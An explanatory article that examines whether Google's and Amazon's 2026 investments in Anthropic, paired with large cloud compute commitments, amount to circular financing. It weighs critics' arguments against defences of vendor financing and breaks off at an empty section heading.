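# Circular financing and Google's investment in Anthropic

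## What Google and Amazon agreed with Anthropic in April 2026

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. For example, a chip maker might buy $1 billion of shares in a start-up, which then orders $1 billion of chips from it. The chip maker has made a sale and received its cash back. This is a form of vendor financing, an older and broader practice in which sellers lend to their buyers, or invest in them, so that they can buy. A tractor manufacturer does the same on a small scale when it lends a farmer the price of a tractor. People who call a deal "circular" usually suspect that the sale depends on the seller's own money, though the definition doesn't require this.

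In April 2026 commentators described two deals as circular. In each, a large technology company agreed to invest in Anthropic, the San Francisco AI developer behind the Claude models, and Anthropic secured computing capacity from the same company. Amazon's deal came on 20 April and Google's on 24 April. Both companies are cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity from their data centres, and both design their own AI chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Google's Gemini models also compete with Claude.

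### The terms as announced

Amazon promised to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones", which it did not describe. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In return, Anthropic expected up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for training and running Claude, with nearly 1 gigawatt in place by the end of 2026. The commitment covered Amazon's Trainium chips through the fourth generation, which Amazon had not yet released, and Anthropic took an option on later generations.

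The industry measures data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. Anthropic's next large deal, with the rocket company SpaceX in May, brought it a little over 0.3 gigawatts, enough for more than 220,000 Nvidia processors.

The Amazon deal's figures don't give a price per gigawatt, because the spending is stated as a minimum ("more than $100 billion") and the capacity as a maximum ("up to 5 gigawatts"). Anthropic could pay well over $100 billion if it takes all the capacity. The companies described the link between Amazon's investment and Anthropic's spending slightly differently. Amazon introduced its investment with the word "Separately", while Anthropic listed it as one of three parts of a single agreement.

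Google promised a larger investment than Amazon but disclosed fewer details. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Google Cloud agreed to deliver 5 gigawatts of capacity over five years, with several more gigawatts possible after that. The companies did not disclose the performance targets or how much Anthropic would pay for the capacity. For the Amazon deal, dollar figures for both the investment and Anthropic's spending were public in April.

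In the autumn, Anthropic disclosed its minimum commitments in the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. A minimum commitment is the amount a customer must pay over a contract whether or not it uses the capacity. A firm that commits to $10 million of cloud services over five years but uses only $8 million's worth still owes the other $2 million, which is called the "true-up". Anthropic's minimums were $121.3 billion for Google and $110.0 billion for Amazon, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Amazon contract runs to April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

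Such a contract gives the supplier a backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but that the supplier has not yet earned. A shipyard that signs a $200 million order for a ferry immediately adds $200 million to its backlog, but earns that revenue only as it builds the ship. Cloud contracts work in much the same way. Sean points out that Anthropic's minimum commitments set a firm minimum for the cloud companies' backlogs, but Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity.

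### Why $350 billion and $380 billion are the same price

News reports gave different valuations of Anthropic for the two deals. Quartz reported $350 billion for both. The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic* gave $380 billion for Amazon's investment, and Tech Newsday's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic* (2026) gave the same figure for Google's.

Both numbers go back to February 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion from a group of investors at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. That valuation includes the new investment, so Anthropic's agreed value before the investment, called its pre-money valuation, was $350 billion.

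Suppose Anthropic had 350 shares at the start of February, worth $1 billion each. The new investors paid $30 billion for 30 new shares, which left 380 shares, still worth $1 billion each. Someone who buys in April at the February price pays $1 billion a share, and a journalist can report the valuation as either $350 billion or $380 billion without getting the price wrong.

Bloomberg's report on the Google deal supports this reading, because it equates the $350 billion with Anthropic's February valuation before the money raised in that round. Its earlier report, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), is less clear. There the $350 billion excludes "the new funding", which could mean only Amazon's $5 billion. In that case, the $350 billion would include the $30 billion raised in February, and Amazon would have paid about 8 per cent less per share than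 the February investors. The simpler reading, that both companies paid February's price, is more likely.

Whichever reading is right, that difference is small compared with the gap between the valuation Amazon and Google got and the valuations other investors had since offered. Bloomberg also reported that those offers valued Anthropic at over $800 billion. No round had closed on such terms, so the offers are weaker evidence than a completed sale. But since February, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown from $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure, even if the recent period was unusually good, so $30 billion corresponds to about $2.5 billion a month. Amazon and Google were buying at a price from before that growth, and in late May Anthropic (2026) raised money at a post-money valuation of $965 billion.

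### Whether Google's 5 gigawatts were new

Google had already promised Anthropic many chips before 24 April, and reports differ on whether the 5 gigawatts included them or was additional.

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, in an expansion worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring well over a gigawatt online in 2026. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on the TPU, for "multiple gigawatts" of capacity starting in 2027. Part of this capacity would come through Google's cloud services and part as TPUs supplied through Broadcom (Google Cloud, 2026). Broadcom put its share at about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing the same day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, this was in addition to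 the gigawatt due in 2026.

The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company* counted the 5 gigawatts announced on 24 April as additional to all the earlier capacity, including the 3.5 gigawatts. The news article *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic in cash and compute* likewise described "a fresh 5 gigawatts". On that count, Anthropic would have 8.5 gigawatts coming from Google and Broadcom, apart from the 2026 capacity. Quartz wrote that the new arrangement "builds on" the agreement with Broadcom, which could mean that the 5 gigawatts are additional to the 3.5 or include them.

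Two pieces of evidence favour the smaller total. One is a figure that was in print before Google announced its investment. The *Financial Times* reported in early April that Anthropic's new agreements could together provide close to 5 gigawatts of additional capacity, according to Digital Look. (heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* relays the newspaper's figure as Anthropic's expected total, so the exact meaning is uncertain, but the number is the same.)

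The other is Anthropic's own count of its computing deals. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, which Anthropic published in May, lists the company's significant deals and has a single entry for Google and Broadcom, "A 5 GW agreement" with the first capacity in 2027. When Anthropic announced its next funding round later that month, it again counted five gigawatts for the two companies together, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic was trying to reassure customers that more capacity was on the way, so it had good reason to list another 3.5 gigawatts if it had them.

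So the 5 gigawatts most likely include the 3.5 that Broadcom disclosed. That would leave about 1.5 gigawatts for Google Cloud to deliver by itself, although none of the companies published such a split in April. The split is somewhat relevant to the charge of circularity, because Anthropic does not pay Google alone for this capacity. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom under a separate contract, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

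### Earlier investments

Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic before. Google put in $300 million in 2023 for a stake of roughly 10 per cent and later added $2 billion. By April 2026 it had invested more than $3 billion and reportedly held about 14 per cent, according to Tech Newsday. Its contract capped the stake at 15 per cent and gave it no votes or board seat, according to The Next Web. Amazon had invested $8 billion since 2023. Earlier deals had also paired investment with cloud spending. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, alongside a cloud commitment of about $100 billion. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* described Amazon's April deal with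 Anthropic as having the same structure as its deal with OpenAI.

### Why Anthropic rented, and why capacity was short

An AI developer needs computing capacity, or compute, to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. Anthropic could not afford to buy that capacity outright. heise cites an estimate of $35 billion to $50 billion for one gigawatt, most of it for hardware. At that rate, the 10 gigawatts in the two April deals would cost $350 billion to $500 billion to build, at least as much as the investors had valued the whole company at. Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February. A cloud provider pays for the buildings and chips first and recovers the money from its customer over years, so a young company can use machines it could not have bought.

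Anthropic had options besides renting computing capacity. In November 2025, it announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres with the infrastructure company Fluidstack. By October 2026, it also had plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But such projects take time, and in spring 2026 Anthropic was short of capacity for its existing customers.

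The shortage arose because Anthropic grew faster than it had planned. Its run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion by early April. Tech Brew reported that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter, eight times what Anthropic had planned for, and quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, giving this as the reason for "difficulties with compute". The 80-fold figure makes sense as an annual pace, since run-rate revenue roughly tripled in the quarter, and revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year. On that reading, Anthropic had planned for about tenfold annual growth, which is what it had reported for each of the previous three years.

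Amodei had also been cautious on purpose. In December 2025 he warned that a developer in Anthropic's position could go under if it even slightly misjudged its spending on compute or its revenue growth, and The Decoder recalled in April that he had kept his estimates conservative for this reason. OpenAI's executives told investors that Anthropic had made a strategic mistake by buying too little compute, and that OpenAI expected to have 30 gigawatts by 2030.

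Customers noticed the shortage. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), the same chips have to serve users and train the next model, so a surge in demand leaves less for both. Anthropic raised prices for its heaviest business users, limited how much subscribers could use Claude within any five hours, and tightened those limits at peak times. Its core services were available about 99.1 per cent of the time, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. That rate amounts to almost 80 hours of downtime a year, compared with an industry ideal of five minutes. Anthropic admitted in its announcement of the Amazon deal that growth had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. The company had some interest in describing demand as overwhelming, since it was advertising a purchase, but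 the rationing and outages support that description, at least for the spring of 2026.

### The first use of "circular" for these deals

The charge of circularity appeared in the first reports. The Decoder's headline on the Amazon deal said Anthropic had promised to spend $100 billion "right back" on Amazon's cloud. The article said critics would point out that the deal had "the circular quality now common in AI investments". It added that the arithmetic would work in the long run only if AI revenue kept pace with the spending.

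Other writers described the circular flow of money without calling it circular. The Next Web wrote that "Amazon funds Anthropic, and Anthropic spends that capital on Amazon's infrastructure". The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026) said that Anthropic "will use it to buy Amazon chips". This went further than the two companies' statements, neither of which reserved the $5 billion for chips.

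When Google's deal followed on the Friday, Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* said that "The AI financing circle keeps circling" and listed the 5 gigawatts from each investor alongside the money. Other coverage did not mention circular financing. Quartz reported Google's investment and the cloud agreement as separate matters, and The News' *Google to invest up to $40bn in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) presented the money as help for a company seeking computing power.

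Amazon's shares rose more than 3 per cent in after-hours trading on 20 April after the news, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon to invest an additional $5 billion in Anthropic*. Google's rose more than 1 per cent on 24 April and hit the day's high on the announcement. Axios noted that technology stocks in general were climbing that Friday, so it is hard to say how much of Google's gain came from the deal.

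## The case that the money goes in a circle and inflates valuations

Critics had been making this argument for about half a year when Google made its April deal. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. A month later the economist Noah Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, observed that almost every article worrying about an AI bust mentioned such deals. The criticism reached Anthropic in November, when it made a deal with Microsoft. Nvidia, whose chips Microsoft's cloud uses, also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic as part of that deal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Investments Add to Fears About Circular AI Deals* (2025) described the company as beginning to follow OpenAI's approach.

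The critics include economists, newsletter writers and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). They often treat three complaints as one: that the suppliers' money makes demand for AI look larger than it is, that Anthropic's share price can't be trusted when its suppliers are among the buyers, and that the companies depend on each other so heavily that they would fall together. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company with plenty of real customers can still have an inflated share price, and a supplier can be hurt by relying on one customer even if that customer's shares are fairly priced.

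### Following $10 billion around the circle

Suppose Google pays Anthropic $10 billion in cash for new shares. Anthropic spends all of it on Google Cloud over the next two years. Supplying that capacity costs Google $6 billion in chips, buildings, electricity and staff. Some time later, new investors buy Anthropic shares at twice the price Google paid. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Step | Google's cash | What Google reports |
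|---|---|---|
| Google buys Anthropic shares | −$10 billion | An asset worth $10 billion |
| Anthropic pays for cloud capacity | +$10 billion | Revenue of $10 billion |
| Google supplies the capacity | −$6 billion | Costs of $6 billion |
| New investors pay twice as much per share | None | A gain of $10 billion |
| Total | −$6 billion | Profit of $14 billion, and an asset worth $20 billion |

Google got its $10 billion back, so its net outlay is the $6 billion it spent supplying the computing capacity. In effect, it bought the shares with that capacity, valued at cost. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, takes a similar view of Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's AI investments. It says that, to a significant extent, the cloud provider is investing by providing computing. It calls this "circular spending"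 and suggests that cloud providers may use it to reduce their potential losses.

The $10 billion at the end is a fair-value gain, the profit a company records when something it owns rises in value, even though no cash comes in. Google's own shares may also rise, because investors pay more for a fast-growing cloud business, and that makes the next investment easier to justify. Hera Hyeonseo Lee, writing in 2026 for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describes these as two loops running on the same dollar. In one, the cloud provider invests in a start-up, the start-up spends the money with the provider, the provider books revenue, and the growth justifies more investment. In the other, the provider's stake in the start-up rises in value and adds directly to its profit.

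In the example, Google gets the shares at a bargain only if it has spare capacity. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same machines, the shares cost Google $10 billion, because it gave up that sale. In 2026 Google could probably have found such a customer. *One Dollar, Three Income Statements*, by the anonymous newsletter writer theboringfinanceguy, reports that Microsoft had about $80 billion of cloud demand it couldn't serve for lack of electricity.

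The rise in Anthropic's share price isn't automatic either. The spending becomes revenue without any outsider's involvement, but for the share price to double, an investor outside the circle has to decide that Anthropic is worth twice as much and buy shares at that price.

### Whether suppliers' money makes demand look larger

Subsidised demand looks the same as ordinary demand until the subsidy stops, according to theboringfinanceguy. A shop that hands out $20 vouchers can't tell from the day's takings how many people would have come with their own money. The short seller Jim Chanos makes this point about AI suppliers, and finds it odd that a company would claim infinite demand while subsidising its buyers.

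The figures for Anthropic's early years support the critics. According to Lee, Anthropic spent $1.35 billion on Amazon's cloud in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The total is about half of the $8 billion that Amazon committed in 2023 and 2024, so Amazon's money alone could have paid the bill for those 21 months.

Google's and Amazon's investments would cover only part of Anthropic's 2026 contracts with them. Google's $40 billion, if Google pays all of it, would cover a third of the $121.3 billion that Anthropic's prospectus gives as its minimum commitment to Google. IEEE ComSoc's *Merry-go-round of dog chasing his tail*, a post on an engineering society's blog, puts that commitment at $200 billion over five years, in which case $40 billion would cover a fifth. Amazon's new $25 billion would cover less than a quarter of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon. The rest has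 to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

Ed Zitron argues in *AI's Circular Psychosis* that Anthropic costs more to run than it earns and that Amazon's investment doesn't cover what Anthropic owes Amazon, so Amazon's future revenue from Anthropic depends on venture capital. This is a serious charge, but it describes a company that depends on outside money, not money going in a circle.

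In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) counts some of the outside money as part of the circle. Amazon and Google helped Anthropic directly by buying its shares, and indirectly because their confidence made other investors more willing to invest. The indirect help is probably real, but it is hard to know where to stop counting it, since almost anyone who invested after 2023 knew that Google and Amazon had already done so. Baker sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer, but he complains that people forget where much of the money came from.

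Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, also puts Anthropic at 80 per cent of Amazon's run-rate revenue from AI. But AI is still a small part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. IEEE ComSoc roughly estimates that AI start-ups provided 6 to 8 per cent of AWS revenue in spring 2026. If Anthropic had stopped paying then, Amazon would have lost most of its AI revenue but less than a tenth of its cloud revenue.

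In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity, and SpaceX bought no Anthropic shares in return. After an initial period, either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic evidently wants capacity enough to buy it from a supplier that has put no money into the company. But it could still be paying SpaceX with other investors' cash, so the contract doesn't settle whether Claude's users want it enough to pay what the capacity costs.

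Sales to those users are better evidence. Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached $47 billion by mid-May, about five times its level at the end of 2025. Even theboringfinanceguy, who shares many of the critics' worries, accepts that much of the demand is real and thinks the honest disagreement is over how much demand the suppliers have manufactured.

### Whether a supplier that invests distorts the share price

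The price of a listed share comes from trades among many buyers and sellers. Anthropic's shares had no such price before the company went public in November 2026. Their value came from the price that a small group of investors, including Google and Amazon, had agreed to pay in the latest funding round.

Eva Roytburg (2026) reported in *Google and Amazon's biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes* that Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, considers the accounting uncontroversial but finds it interesting that Google and Amazon can influence the value of their stakes in Anthropic by doing business with it. A cloud contract helps Anthropic grow, which raises its share price and the value of the supplier's stake. Amazon told Roytburg that its investment is separate from its commercial relationship with Anthropic.

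Roytburg concludes that the more Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, the more profit they can report. Taken literally, this is wrong. A company that pays $10 billion for shares at the going price owns $10 billion of shares, and it makes a profit only if somebody else later pays more. Lee, who is more careful, calls the circularity "partial, but it is real". New investors do their own research and set the price in each round, but they know that Google and Amazon have promised to keep Anthropic supplied.

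*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Jared James Grogan, 2026) goes much further, arguing that market discipline disappears when the investor and the supplier are the same company. An ordinary venture investor presses a start-up to spend as little as it can on infrastructure, but a cloud provider collects that spending as high-margin revenue and so has little reason to object. In Grogan's account, heavy spending also helps to sell the next round of shares, because it makes AI look like a business that few rivals can afford to enter. Each new group of investors then treats the previous valuation as a floor.

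The $10 billion example shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose Anthropic finds a way to do the same work with $7 billion of capacity. Google, which reportedly owned 14 per cent of Anthropic in April, would gain 14 per cent of the $3 billion saved, or $420 million, as would any other investor with that stake. But Google would also lose $3 billion of sales and, at the profit margin in the example, $1.2 billion of profit. So Google would be better off if Anthropic never found the saving. The same is true of any supplier whose profit margin is larger than its stake in the customer, unless it can sell the spare capacity to someone else.

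Grogan supports the argument by setting Amazon's $8 billion investment beside Anthropic's purchases of Amazon's chips and cloud services. He then traces Anthropic's valuation from $4.1 billion in April 2022 to $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Amazon's stake had reached $60.6 billion by then, a figure based partly on Amazon's own assumptions because the stake had no market price. He cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported training a strong reasoning model for under $6 million, as evidence that the heavy spending was unnecessary.

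Anthropic's valuation climbed fastest while Amazon was heavily involved, but its sales climbed just as fast. Its run-rate revenue rose from about $3 billion in May 2025 to $47 billion a year later, and its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Both increases are roughly sixteenfold, so investors were paying about 20 times run-rate revenue at both the start and the end. They may have been paying too much all along, but sales growth is enough to explain the rise. Grogan's account of the circular deals doesn't compare Anthropic with a similar developer whose suppliers hadn't invested, which it would need to do to isolate the suppliers' effect.

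He also claims that cloud providers charge their AI partners more than a competitive price because the partners can't switch to another provider. But the FTC staff found that some of the discounts cloud providers gave their AI partners were significantly larger than certain discounts they advertised publicly, although the staff couldn't tell how they compared with other customers' private deals. Anthropic can also bargain for better terms, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft all want its business.

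Even if Google profits when Anthropic buys more computing capacity than it needs, Google would need some way to make that happen, and its shares in Anthropic carry no votes and no board seat. Anthropic's mistake in early 2026 was to have too little capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its backers had encouraged it to buy too much.

The April deals count against the claim that suppliers push up Anthropic's valuation. Google and Amazon invested at a valuation of $350 billion while other investors were offering to buy at valuations above $800 billion. A supplier that wanted to inflate the value of its stake would have paid more. The discount favoured Google, which suggests that Anthropic accepted it to secure scarce chips. If so, $350 billion was the price of a package that included access to computing capacity, and it understated what the shares would have fetched on their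 own. This differs from the account by theboringfinanceguy, which treats part of Google's investment as the cost of winning a cloud customer.

When the price did jump, in May, outside investors seem to have led the round. According to a comment on the IEEE ComSoc post, the *Financial Times* reported that four investment firms, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, had agreed to lead it.

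The suppliers' share prices may also be inflated. Baker calculates that Amazon's shares cost 21 times its reported earnings but nearly 40 times its earnings from operations, because so much of the reported profit came from its Anthropic stake. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the ratio rises from about 15 to 20. Investors who look only at reported earnings could easily think both companies are cheaper than they are.

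None of this establishes what Anthropic's shares are worth. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash flows can't justify. They measure it as the natural logarithm of the price minus that of the estimated value. If a company's prospects justify a valuation of $600 billion and its shares sell at a valuation of $900 billion, the result is about 0.41. A fairly priced company scores zero. The $600 billion is hard to estimate because small changes in the assumed growth or profit margins can change it a lot. Wang and Chen write that the valuations of private AI developers "may embed circular financing", but they present this as a possibility to investigate and don't claim to have found it.

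### Whether the companies would fall together

Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management told Fortune (2025) that the companies around Nvidia were "starting to become interwoven". IEEE ComSoc estimated that by spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made up about half of the backlog at Oracle, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Share prices have already reacted to trouble elsewhere in the network. theboringfinanceguy describes three episodes from 2026:

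- In February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI had stalled. Oracle, which wasn't part of that deal, felt the need to announce that its own relationship with OpenAI was unaffected.
- In late June reports that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing gave Oracle its worst week in years. OpenAI owes Oracle more than $300 billion under a cloud contract and needs investors' money to pay it.
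- On 1 July Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to sell surplus computing capacity. AMD, which supplies Meta with chips, lost about $65 billion of market value in a day.

None of the three set off a wider fall. They are also weaker evidence against circular financing than they may seem, because much of the danger comes from having one very large customer. Oracle would be exposed to OpenAI even if no supplier had bought an OpenAI share. Circular financing adds a second loss, because a cloud provider that owns part of a failing customer loses the value of its shares along with the revenue.

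Circular financing may also delay a customer's financial trouble. If the customer runs short of money, a supplier with a $100 billion contract at stake has a strong reason to invest a few billion more, and to outsiders that investment looks much like confidence in the customer.

### The telecoms boom as a precedent

Critics often compare the AI deals with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Chanos estimates that new local telephone companies and fibre builders, two of the boom's most cash-hungry industries, spent about $100 billion between 1998 and 2002. He said in a podcast interview, reported by 张 in *上游订单爆表、下游不计代价！“大空头”查诺斯：AI这笔账为什么算不过来*, that a single company now spends more than that on AI infrastructure in one year. Amazon planned to spend roughly $200 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI.

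Lucent and Nortel, two makers of telecoms equipment, lent their customers billions of dollars to buy their products, and later discovered that many of those customers had been relying on these loans to keep going. Suppose Lucent lent a new telephone company $100 million for switches. Lucent would record the sale at once. If the customer then went bankrupt and could repay only $20 million, Lucent would lose the other $80 million, perhaps years after reporting the revenue.

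Global Crossing and Qwest, which both owned fibre networks, instead swapped identical capacity and recorded it as revenue. If each "sold" the other $100 million of capacity, each could report $100 million of sales, although neither had gained a customer or any money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, took enforcement action.

Lucent's loans were lawful vendor financing for real equipment, while the swaps were sham sales. The AI deals are like the loans, because Anthropic pays for computing capacity, receives it and uses it to run Claude. Even firm critics such as Lee and theboringfinanceguy agree that the deals involve no fraud.

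The comparison with Lucent has limits. Lucent's customers had to repay their loans even when business was bad. Google and Amazon have mostly bought shares in Anthropic, which never has to repay that money, so their investment can't push it into bankruptcy. This protects Anthropic more than the investors, since shareholders are paid last when a company fails.

Not all of Anthropic's suppliers have chosen shares, either. Part of Amazon's earlier investment was in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic $42 billion to lease its chips* (Mark, 2026), published in October, describes a loan that looks much more like Lucent's. The blog that published it is a weak source and calls the arrangement a "scam", but Rijo's report on the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus gives the same $42 billion, at 9 per cent interest. The reply that suppliers have provided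 "equity, not loans" is therefore true of Google's April investment but not of Broadcom's loan.

A better reply is that Anthropic has far more revenue than a company that survives on its suppliers' money. But Chanos thinks the telecoms era had stronger customers. He says the businesses that ultimately paid for the networks, such as Bank of America and Coca-Cola, stayed profitable and only cut their orders, whereas today almost everyone except the largest cloud providers depends on venture capital or heavy borrowing.

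But Coca-Cola used telephone networks and didn't build them. Anthropic is more like the telephone companies, with the businesses that pay for Claude in Coca-Cola's position. Many of those businesses are presumably profitable too, and like Coca-Cola they could cut their orders.

The AI chips that the money buys are in heavier use than the fibre laid during the telecoms boom. Telecoms companies laid that fibre based on forecasts that internet traffic would double every 100 days, and much of it lay idle after the crash. According to Dubach, in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, Nvidia says that customers still make heavy use of its A100 chips, which date from 2020, and Anthropic was rationing Claude in spring 2026 for lack of capacity. Exceptions include Meta's surplus and the chips that Chanos says are piling up in warehouses until data centres are ready for them.

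Fibre lasts longer than chips. The cables laid during the telecoms boom eventually carried the modern internet, long after many of their first owners had failed. If demand for AI dipped for five years, most of today's chips would be obsolete by the time it recovered.

Nvidia rejects the charge of circular financing, saying that its investments are small compared with its revenue and that AI start-ups raise most of their money from outside investors. Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, was not persuaded. "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco," he wrote. Unlike Enron, which was a fraud, Cisco sold real network equipment to real customers, but its shares still fell by nearly 90 per cent after March 2000.

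## The case that the deals are ordinary financing for real demand

Dario Amodei summarised the defence at a conference in December 2025, four months before the Google deal. He said that one company has money to invest and "an interest, because they're selling the chips", while the other expects the revenue to arrive in time but doesn't have $50 billion at hand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How the AI Industry Runs on Its Own Money* calls this reasonable, but replies that the whole industry then depends on Amodei being "pretty confident" about the revenue.

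Manufacturers such as Caterpillar and Boeing finance their customers without much controversy. Defenders of the AI deals say that financing chips is no different, provided the chips earn enough to justify their cost. Most of them are executives of the companies involved, including Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, and the chief executives of Amazon and Google, Andy Jassy and Sundar Pichai. They have an obvious interest in defending the deals, but some of their claims can be compared with published results.

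### Outside customers

Smith asks whether the AI deals are vendor financing or "round-tripping", meaning sham sales like the telecoms companies' capacity swaps. In vendor financing, unlike round-tripping, the buyer uses what it bought to make something for other people.

Circular financing is harmless only if customers outside the loop buy Claude and eventually pay more than it costs to supply. Suppose Anthropic spends $100 of Google's money on computing. If customers pay $130 for the result, their payments can fund the next $100 of computing, and the source of the first $100 hardly matters. If they pay only $60, someone has to put in another $40 each time.

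There is good evidence that outsiders buy Claude. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as two months earlier, though that alone confirms only about $1 billion of the $30 billion run-rate revenue. Rao said in a May podcast interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, that nine of the ten largest US companies were customers and that Anthropic's annualised "net dollar retention" was above 500 per cent. This measure compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year ago, so those who had been paying $1 million would on average be paying more than $5 million. "Annualised" may mean that Anthropic scaled up growth from a shorter period.

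It is harder to tell from what the company said that spring whether customers pay enough. Rao called the return on Anthropic's computing "robust" without giving a number. He also said that Anthropic raises money more because its growth is uncertain than to cover losses. The research firm IDC (2026) considers the suppliers' revenue growth real "but not cleanly separable from investment activity". That seems right, since Anthropic pays its cloud bills with money pooled from customers and investors.

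### Scarce capacity

A company that can't meet existing demand has little reason to fund its customers' purchases. On 29 April, five days after news of the Anthropic investment, Pichai told investors on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google was short of computing capacity and that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it had been able to meet demand.

The results since then fit his description. Google Cloud's revenue grew 63 per cent in the first quarter and 82 per cent in the second, Pichai told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). In the third it grew 103 per cent, to $30.7 billion, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is a margin of 36 per cent, up from about 24 per cent a year earlier. One would expect margins to rise in a seller's market. But they wouldn't reveal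 a subsidy that Google paid by buying a customer's shares, because the price of the shares isn't a cost of the cloud business.

Other suppliers reported the same shortage. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said in its August *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out". It also said that prices for older chips were at or above what they were years ago.

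A commenter on Noahpinion, Smith's newsletter, asked why Nvidia would fund its buyers if demand were strong, and took its investments as a sign that demand might be weaker than the hype suggests. Google, at least, has a plausible reason to fund a buyer even when demand is strong. A supplier with more would-be buyers than machines can choose among them and ask for cheap shares as part of the price, as Google's discount suggests it did.

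However, AI developers that took investment from their suppliers make up much of the queue, so the evidence of scarcity is not fully independent. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the largest cloud companies' backlog in spring 2026. Google also has other sources of growth. Pichai told investors in April that revenue from products built on Google's own generative models had grown nearly 800 per cent in a year, and that cloud customers were exceeding their initial commitments by 45 per cent.

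Timing is a bigger problem for this argument. The shortage was in 2026, but most of the new capacity for Anthropic starts in 2027 and the agreement covers five years. Scarcity explains why Google didn't need to buy demand when it signed, but it isn't evidence that other customers will want the same machines in 2030.

### What a supplier knows about its customer

A start-up's cloud provider can see how much computing it uses every hour, while outside investors see its accounts only a few times a year. Amazon and Google also resell Claude to their cloud customers, through Bedrock and Vertex AI, so they can see whether other businesses are adopting or dropping it. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, Amazon is the only cloud provider whose AI business consists mostly of selling models' output by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write. The others mainly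 sign multi-year rental contracts.

The argument is that a cloud provider that can see Anthropic's usage probably has good grounds for investing billions. But each provider sees only part of the business, because Anthropic also sells directly to customers. Usage also doesn't show profit, since a data centre is just as busy when Anthropic sells Claude below cost as when it sells at a healthy margin. Lucent could see its customers' orders and still lent to many that couldn't pay.

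Google also has the interest that Amodei mentioned. An investment fund buys Anthropic shares because it expects them to rise. Google might buy them for that reason, or to win a cloud contract, or to keep a large user for its chips. So even if Google knows more than the fund does, its decision to invest is weaker evidence of what the shares are worth.

### Paying in stages

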